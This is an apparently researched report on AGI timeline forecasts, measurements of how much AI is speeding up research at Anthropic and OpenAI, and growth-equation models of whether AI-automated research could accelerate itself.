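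The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and the group concedes that it may have unknowingly favoured its existing views. It also compared real events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

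AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows how much Kokotajlo's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, have changed. His median was about 2070 in 2018, 2027 at the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. Several newspapers exaggerated the latest delay by comparing Kokotajlo's new median with 2027, which had been the group's single most likely year. His median when *AI 2027* came out was 2028. The difference between 2028 and 2030 means little because these medians have changed so much.

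### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Surveys give much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every *occupation* by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart even though machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks.

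*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date for automating all occupations to the time firms need to put AI to use. But in both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only what would be feasible and to ignore adoption. The researchers don't know what caused the gap between the answers, but they suspect it was how they asked the questions. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having a hard case in mind may have led them to give later dates. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

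Another change in the question's wording doubled the forecast time until machines could do all tasks. Some respondents named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of this, and their answers came to 17 years. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years. The survey is therefore weak evidence for any particular date. It is better evidence that opinion was moving, since the date for all tasks had been 2060 one year earlier. The answers are also old, dating from October 2023.

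Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026, of a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AGI comes this century, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

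The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100. If it is included, the year by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving is closer to 2057.

These experts have been too slow on questions that events have since tested. They expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but at a doubling time of four months Mythos's successors would get there in late 2026, and at seven months in early 2027. In the panel's first report, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution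 to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. These results are a good reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but they don't show by how much, because many of the tested questions concern maths and software, where AI has improved fastest.

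### Milestones and assumptions

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| METR's small model | February 2026 | 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
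| Kokotajlo, uplift method | August 2026 | All coding at an AI company | October 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Expert level at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2028 |

Each modeller's date shifts by one to three years depending on the milestone. Kokotajlo's two dates are 13 months apart. In January 2026, Lifland expected the Automated Coder in mid-2032 and expert-level AI in January 2035.

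The date can be earlier if the milestone is less demanding. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. AI's success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. However, success required only minimally sufficient quality, and jobs usually include some tasks that aren't text-based.

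Assumptions matter far more than definitions. The experts' definition of AGI is in most respects easier to meet than Kokotajlo's milestone, because it requires AI to beat good professionals at most of their tasks, while his requires AI to match top experts at nearly everything. Yet the experts' date is more than 20 years later. The panel's question was when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could add some delay, but hardly two decades.

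Lifland and Kokotajlo differ much less, and a comment by Lifland under the April update explains the difference. Their settings give arrival dates for the Automated Coder that are 17 months apart. About four of those months come from the current doubling time of the time horizon, which is four months for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland, according to the AI Futures Project discussion. Another 14 come from the horizon that AI needs before it can replace a coding staff. Kokotajlo estimated that AI would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human one year, while Lifland's estimate was 125 years. Nobody has measured the required horizon, and it isn't clear how anyone could.

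The shape of the trend can matter even more. METR's Kwa found that changing only the AI Futures Model's assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A forecaster who distrusts benchmark trends can therefore get dates close to the experts' from Kokotajlo's own model.

Some forecasts are earlier than any in the table. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. In November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research. That date is the early end of a range, so the experts' median could be several years later.

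### Money, chips and power

Compute can't keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely, so the models include a slowdown. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth then drops to twofold a year in 2030 and declines to 1.25-fold by 2058, while growth in the number of researchers falls from 100% a year to 10%.

Spending in 2026 shows no slowdown yet. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, put the year's investment in AI infrastructure at perhaps $600 billion and said the world's AI compute was tripling every year. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune, about 1.8 times what they spent in 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would take their spending past $4 trillion a year, around 4% of world output. AI would need enormous revenue to justify that. Wiblin estimated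 that OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of 2026, far more than most people expected but well short of what the data centres cost.

Chips may become the tighter limit. The number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year, according to Wiblin. The rest of the growth in AI compute has to come from better chips or from giving AI a larger share of chip production, and that share can't exceed 100%. Tight supply is already affecting prices. The cost of a given amount of compute had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade, but the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. Data centres also need electricity, and new power supplies take time to build.

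A slowdown around 2030 would hardly affect a forecast of 2028, but it could push a later one back by years. At the recent rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in just under three years. If growth in compute fell to 1.25-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same gain would take more than five years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. This helps explain why Lifland has a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder but still leaves a 10% chance that it comes after 2085.

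Governments or companies could also slow AI development on purpose. The AI Futures Project excluded this possibility from its August dates by assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

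## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

By autumn 2026, AI was probably speeding up progress at Anthropic, the company with the most published evidence, by a factor of 1.3 to 2. Much larger numbers, such as eightfold and 52-fold, are also real measurements, but of other things.

### Code, output and progress

When a company writes much more code, the amount of useful research each person gets done usually rises by less, and the speed at which the company's models improve rises by less still. People often confuse these three measures.

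One reason is that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 hours now takes 46 (6 for the faster part and 40 for the rest), so the researcher works about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 40 hours, so the researcher could work at most 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made an important calculation in the company's Gemini model 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

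Faster coding also doesn't give researchers more compute for experiments. Kwa (2026) uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed-up in progress = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, the 2.2-fold gain in labour in the example makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require each researcher to get 3.5 times as much done. The exponents are guesses, but the gain in progress is smaller than the gain in labour for any labour exponent below 1.

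### Anthropic's figures

Most of the well-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to this for four years, so the fixes were useful but didn't save four years of work.

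In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the work they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

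Taken literally, a fourfold gain would make AI worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In February, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the total speed-up from coding models at only 15% to 20%. Staff who rated Claude Opus 4.6, the model available at about that time, gave a median of twofold. Under Greenblatt's formula, a twofold gain would produce a 46% speed-up, so either the staff were too optimistic or Amodei was too cautious.

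The 52-fold figure comes from a test in which Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold, so Claude has become far better than people at this narrow kind of optimisation. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up in real training.

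Claude is less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and their choice left room for improvement, then asked its models to suggest a better step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. In 127 other moments, where the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

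In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much research Claude leads. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages, grouped them into categories and had Claude rate how far AI had automated each one. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

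Claude produced these ratings by judging its own role, and they measure a share of work rather than a speed-up. If that 26% of the work used to take 26% of each researcher's time and now took none, with nothing else changed, each researcher would get only 1.35 times as much done. The true gain could be larger because AI also helps with most of the other work.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) mostly covers how much the company's researchers use AI. By mid-August, AI agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

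However, running time is an input, so a day an agent spends on a failed attempt adds as much to the total as a day spent on a successful one. OpenAI was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but its compute had grown significantly too.

People still had to steer the harder work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. METR (2026) warns that halving the number of interventions would not halve the human work, because the remaining failures would probably be more complex. High-level planning made up very little of the work OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as its measures of code, experiments and agent use.

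### Trials and surveys outside the companies

The most direct way to measure AI's effect on output is to randomly choose which tasks people can use it for. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved too much since then for the slowdown to be much of a guide to 2026, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports such as Anthropic's fourfold median.

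METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but the design stopped working because more and more developers didn't want to work without AI and declined to take part (METR, 2026). The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so data from those who remain would understate its benefits.

A newer design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In a pilot listed in its *Research Notes* for November 2026, METR randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. This kind of trial can show how much a better model helps, but not how much either model helps compared with no AI.

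METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method, using an AI judge to estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These are closer to upper limits than to typical gains, since they cover only tasks the staff chose to give to AI.

METR (2026) surveyed a broader group of engineers and researchers, who estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work.

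### Are discoveries coming faster?

If AI makes researchers much more productive, discoveries should come faster. METR compared public records from 2026 with those from earlier years and found that discoveries of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by early August 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. Mathematics had probably sped up too, but this was harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value.

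METR found no clear speed-up in algorithms, which are closer to AI research. It examined seven long-running measures of progress, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small image classifier. Even the two to which AI had contributed showed no clear change in pace.

One of those two was the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. The contest resembles pretraining research on a tiny scale, and AI developers have widely adopted one method invented for it. METR's *Notes* list an April 2026 analysis that sorted the contest's improvements into human and AI contributions. By August, METR had counted five improvements that people credited to AI, which made up a fairly small share of the overall progress. Progress had sped up after September 2025, possibly because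 contestants were using AI without saying so.

In July 2026 METR used the same contest to measure what AI can do alone. It defined an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which people and the agent would achieve equal improvements. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contestants that a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, at a cost of very roughly $2,500.

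METR then had several models try to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, and $3,000 would pay a person to make an improvement of about 1.2%. AI working alone therefore had little effect on this problem. The result doesn't cover people working with AI, which is how the companies do most of their research, and stronger models have come out since.

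The public records could also miss much of AI's effect, because AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret, while people who find software vulnerabilities often publish them. But if AI had made algorithm research several times as productive everywhere, the effect should have appeared in at least some of the seven series.

### Does eight times the code mean twice the research?

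Kwa argues that Anthropic's code figure implies a large gain in research per person, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree. He starts with a standard economic formula for research output Y:

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

If code output grows by a factor of M and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that β is 0.5, so eight times as much code would produce 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as much research.

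This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Other values turn out to make little difference, because they also have to fit the eightfold rise in code:

- If the elasticity is 0.5, code is a poor substitute for other work. As coding gets faster, researchers move most of their time elsewhere and spend only 17% of it on code. They must then write code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. The time they save lets them do more of everything else, so research output rises 2.75-fold.
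- If the elasticity is 3, code is a good substitute. Researchers now spend 95% of their time coding and need to be only 4.2 times as fast. Research output rises 3.07-fold.

The Amdahl example assumed that a project always needs the same mix of work. If coding originally took half of researchers' time, that assumption can't fit Anthropic's data, which show an eightfold rise in code output. Even if AI cut coding time to zero, researchers could only double their other work, and their code output would double too. They must now be producing much more code for each unit of other work.

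Kwa also considers the possibility that AI speeds up simple code more than important code. That reduces the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7.

The weakest input is the assumption that coding took half of researchers' time. Kwa chose that figure because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. In the simple formula, research more than doubles only if coding took more than a third of their time. If it took 30%, eight times as much code gives 1.9 times as much research.

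AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. With that correction, Anthropic's code output rose only 4.4-fold, and the version with simple and important code gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and output per person still went from 2.5 times the old level then to eight times in mid-2026.

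The formula also assumes that researchers write extra code only while it is worth their time. If they build tools that hardly help, or just enjoy coding with AI, the calculation overstates the gain. But it leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive, the result would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. This is plausible for mid-2026, but a value slightly below two would fit the same data.

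### METR's study inside Anthropic

Researchers who look at how fast models improve don't have to work out what code is worth. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers.

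METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is that growth in AECI scores became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

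METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the faster progress, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for METR's low figure and 2.6 for its high one. The 80% is the least certain number in this calculation, and outsiders can't check it.

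Anthropic's own estimate is similar. Its public risk report in August described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a value above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private report.

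### What range is defensible?

The table puts the main estimates on the same scale. For the staff survey and Kwa's estimates, the last column uses Greenblatt's formula with compute unchanged. For METR's figures, it includes only the 80% of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI.

| Estimate for Anthropic | Period | Research per person | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | not given | 1.15–1.2 |
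| Median of 130 staff | March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Kwa, allowing for longer code | April–June 2026 | 1.8–2.1 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Kwa, central estimate | April–June 2026 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's private report | August 2026 | not given | just below 2 |
| METR, including other developers' models | October 2026 | not given | 1.3 |
| METR, main estimate | October 2026 | not given | 1.8 |

The staff survey deserves the least weight, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Amodei's figure predates most of the growth in AI use during 2026. The other estimates suggest that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.3 to 2 in autumn 2026, with 1.7 as a reasonable central value. At 1.7, Anthropic makes a year's worth of progress in about seven months. A factor above 2 is possible, but only at the high end of METR's uncertainty range or if self-reports are taken nearly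 at face value.

A reasonable range for research per person is 1.8 to 3. Neither range necessarily applies to other companies. OpenAI's figures on agent use suggest that AI is having a large effect there too, but we can't convert them into a speed-up without knowing how much of the agents' work was useful.

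## When would AI progress accelerate itself?

An AI that makes research 1.7 times as fast speeds up progress without necessarily making it keep accelerating. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, even if its developer hires nobody and buys no more chips. AI is probably not good enough for this yet, though its effect on research is growing. Once AI does all the research, whether progress keeps accelerating depends mainly on a ratio called r. It does if r is above 1, and most estimates of r fall between 0.5 and 2.

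### The growth equation

Most analyses use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity in a whole economy. Chan and colleagues write it for AI as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software quality, which covers algorithms, training data and code. In the simplest version, A is algorithmic efficiency. E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast software quality rises.

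The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve software twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work and coordination takes time. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

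growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate.

Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so β is usually above zero. The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. They compared research effort with results in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, and found that maintaining the same rate of progress took more and more researchers. The chip industry came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density every two years.

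Progress is steady when research labour grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In the equation, that happens when λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

This ratio, called the returns to research effort (r), is the number of times software quality doubles each time research labour doubles. If r is 2, doubling the labour eventually makes software four times as good.

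### When AI does all the research

Better software doesn't give a company more human researchers, but it can give it more AI researchers. Suppose AI can do every research task, and an improvement halves the computing power needed to run it. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is therefore proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

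dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each time software quality doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the extra difficulty divides it by 2^β. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. It stays constant if r is exactly 1, so growth is exponential, and it falls if r is below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

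Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β instead of the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can otherwise be quite different. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32, the ratio is 1.25 and the exponent is 1.08.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, explains the threshold with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two AIs. The table shows what happens next if each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and if it takes 1.5 times as many.

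| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. If the number of papers triples, r is 0.63, so the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows down. If the number of papers rises by half, r is 1.71 and progress speeds up, theoretically reaching infinity after eight months.

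So progress can accelerate even as research gets harder, as long as the difficulty rises slowly enough. In computer hardware, for example, r has been high even though chip research has become much harder. Forethought cites estimates by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research halved the price of computing power five to seven times, although these estimates may be too high.

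Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and software quality takes one month to double just after AI takes over the research. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but Forethought calculates that software would still become about 30 times as good in a little under a year.

The assumption E = kA holds exactly only if A measures how efficiently AI runs. Ord points out that the equation then describes a "labour explosion", with more AI researchers but not smarter ones. If A measures training efficiency, better software produces more capable AI instead of more copies. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it would take to match one much smarter researcher. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour still rises in proportion to A, but they concede that this is questionable.

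### Estimating r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research labour. If efficiency triples in a year while labour doubles, r is about 1.6. If labour also triples, r is 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend this method only for rough calculations, because it can mislead when growth isn't steady or when λ is small.

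Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They took published estimates of how fast software had improved in each field and used the number of papers as a stand-in for research labour, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they assumed that progress had been steady. They then used Bayesian statistics, which combine data with prior assumptions, to find which values of λ and β were plausible.

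The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in either.

A second method gave a lower number, 0.96. Ho and Whitfill looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted these by their rough shares of research spending, two-thirds for compute and one-third for staff, and found that total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency in language models grew about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of input growth gives 0.96. This method counts OpenAI's compute directly, but it ignores all the research OpenAI borrowed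 from elsewhere.

Computer chess has better data, because ratings record how the strength of chess programs has changed over time. Forethought reports an r of about 0.8 for chess, compared with 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. An r below 1 in a field with unusually good data slightly weakens the case for acceleration. But chess programs are not much like language models, and one field is weak evidence about another when the estimates vary this much.

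#### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

Computing power grew quickly in the years the AI estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to software may have come from more hardware. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves a lot of compute in large training runs but much less in small ones. If hardware stopped growing, AI researchers would also lose the easy discoveries that become available whenever developers reach a new scale. Both effects would make r lower in a software-only acceleration than in the past. Forethought's best guess for r is about 1 to 4, which falls to about 0.5 to 2 after allowing for fixed hardware, partly because a shortage of compute could also limit experiments.

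The estimates of r may also be too low. Most cover only pretraining, leaving out gains from later training and from the tools developers build around a model. They also treat greater ability as equivalent to more researchers. If a brilliant researcher can make discoveries that any number of mediocre ones would miss, more capable AI would add more to research than the equation allows.

Errors in measuring labour could make the estimate of r too high or too low. Language models use a technique called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers about language leaves out some relevant work. But counting all computer vision papers would include a lot of work that didn't contribute to language models. The effect on r depends on how fast the omitted work grew. Academic research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would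 lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

A more basic problem is that the data often can't show that research effort matters at all. Erdil and colleagues found that often no available measure of effort predicts progress better than a model in which effort has no effect. With data this poor, it is hard to rule out any value of r between about 0.5 and 2, and the central estimates above 1 are only a mild reason to expect acceleration.

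Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, it can't stay there forever. Software on a fixed set of chips must eventually approach some physical limit, and r would fall below 1 before then. Nobody knows how far above human-level AI that limit is.

### Ten times faster after 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could speed up. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which is 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

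They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone doubles training efficiency. The next doublings take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2.0 months and so on. The growth rate is ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software is 512 times as good as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The formula reaches infinity less than two months later, so something would have to slow progress soon after this point, if not before.

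How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference λ−β, which is the weakest part of the calculation and could be badly wrong. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill agree that such values are unrealistic. They hope that the ratio λ/β is still roughly right, because the data constrain it better than they constrain either exponent. But the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates.

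*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's automation model, derives a β of 0.32 from a λ of 0.4 and an r of 1.25. That r is not far from the earlier 1.39, but λ−β is only 0.08 instead of 0.39. If the first doubling again took 4.5 months, each doubling would take about 95% as long as the last, and progress would become ten times faster after a little more than six years instead of 17 months.

The starting speed is also uncertain, and the example may set it too low. It assumes that progress is no faster than today when full automation arrives, even though AI would already have added an enormous amount of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens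 a day would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that AI able to match expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

The growth equation is not much help in predicting what 20 million researchers would do. Economists have tested it mostly where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. It also sets no limit on how much work people or AIs can do in parallel, so by its logic infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. The 17-month figure is best read as an illustration of how r works, not as a forecast.

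### How strong is the feedback today?

AI doesn't do all the research yet, so an r above 1 isn't enough to make progress accelerate itself now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out a condition that also applies when people still do part of the work. They follow one trip around the feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and progress accelerates itself if their product is above 1:

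(return to research) × (research effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the same ratio as r, except that research effort includes human staff, AI and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues set this return to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and experimental compute have each grown about threefold a year.

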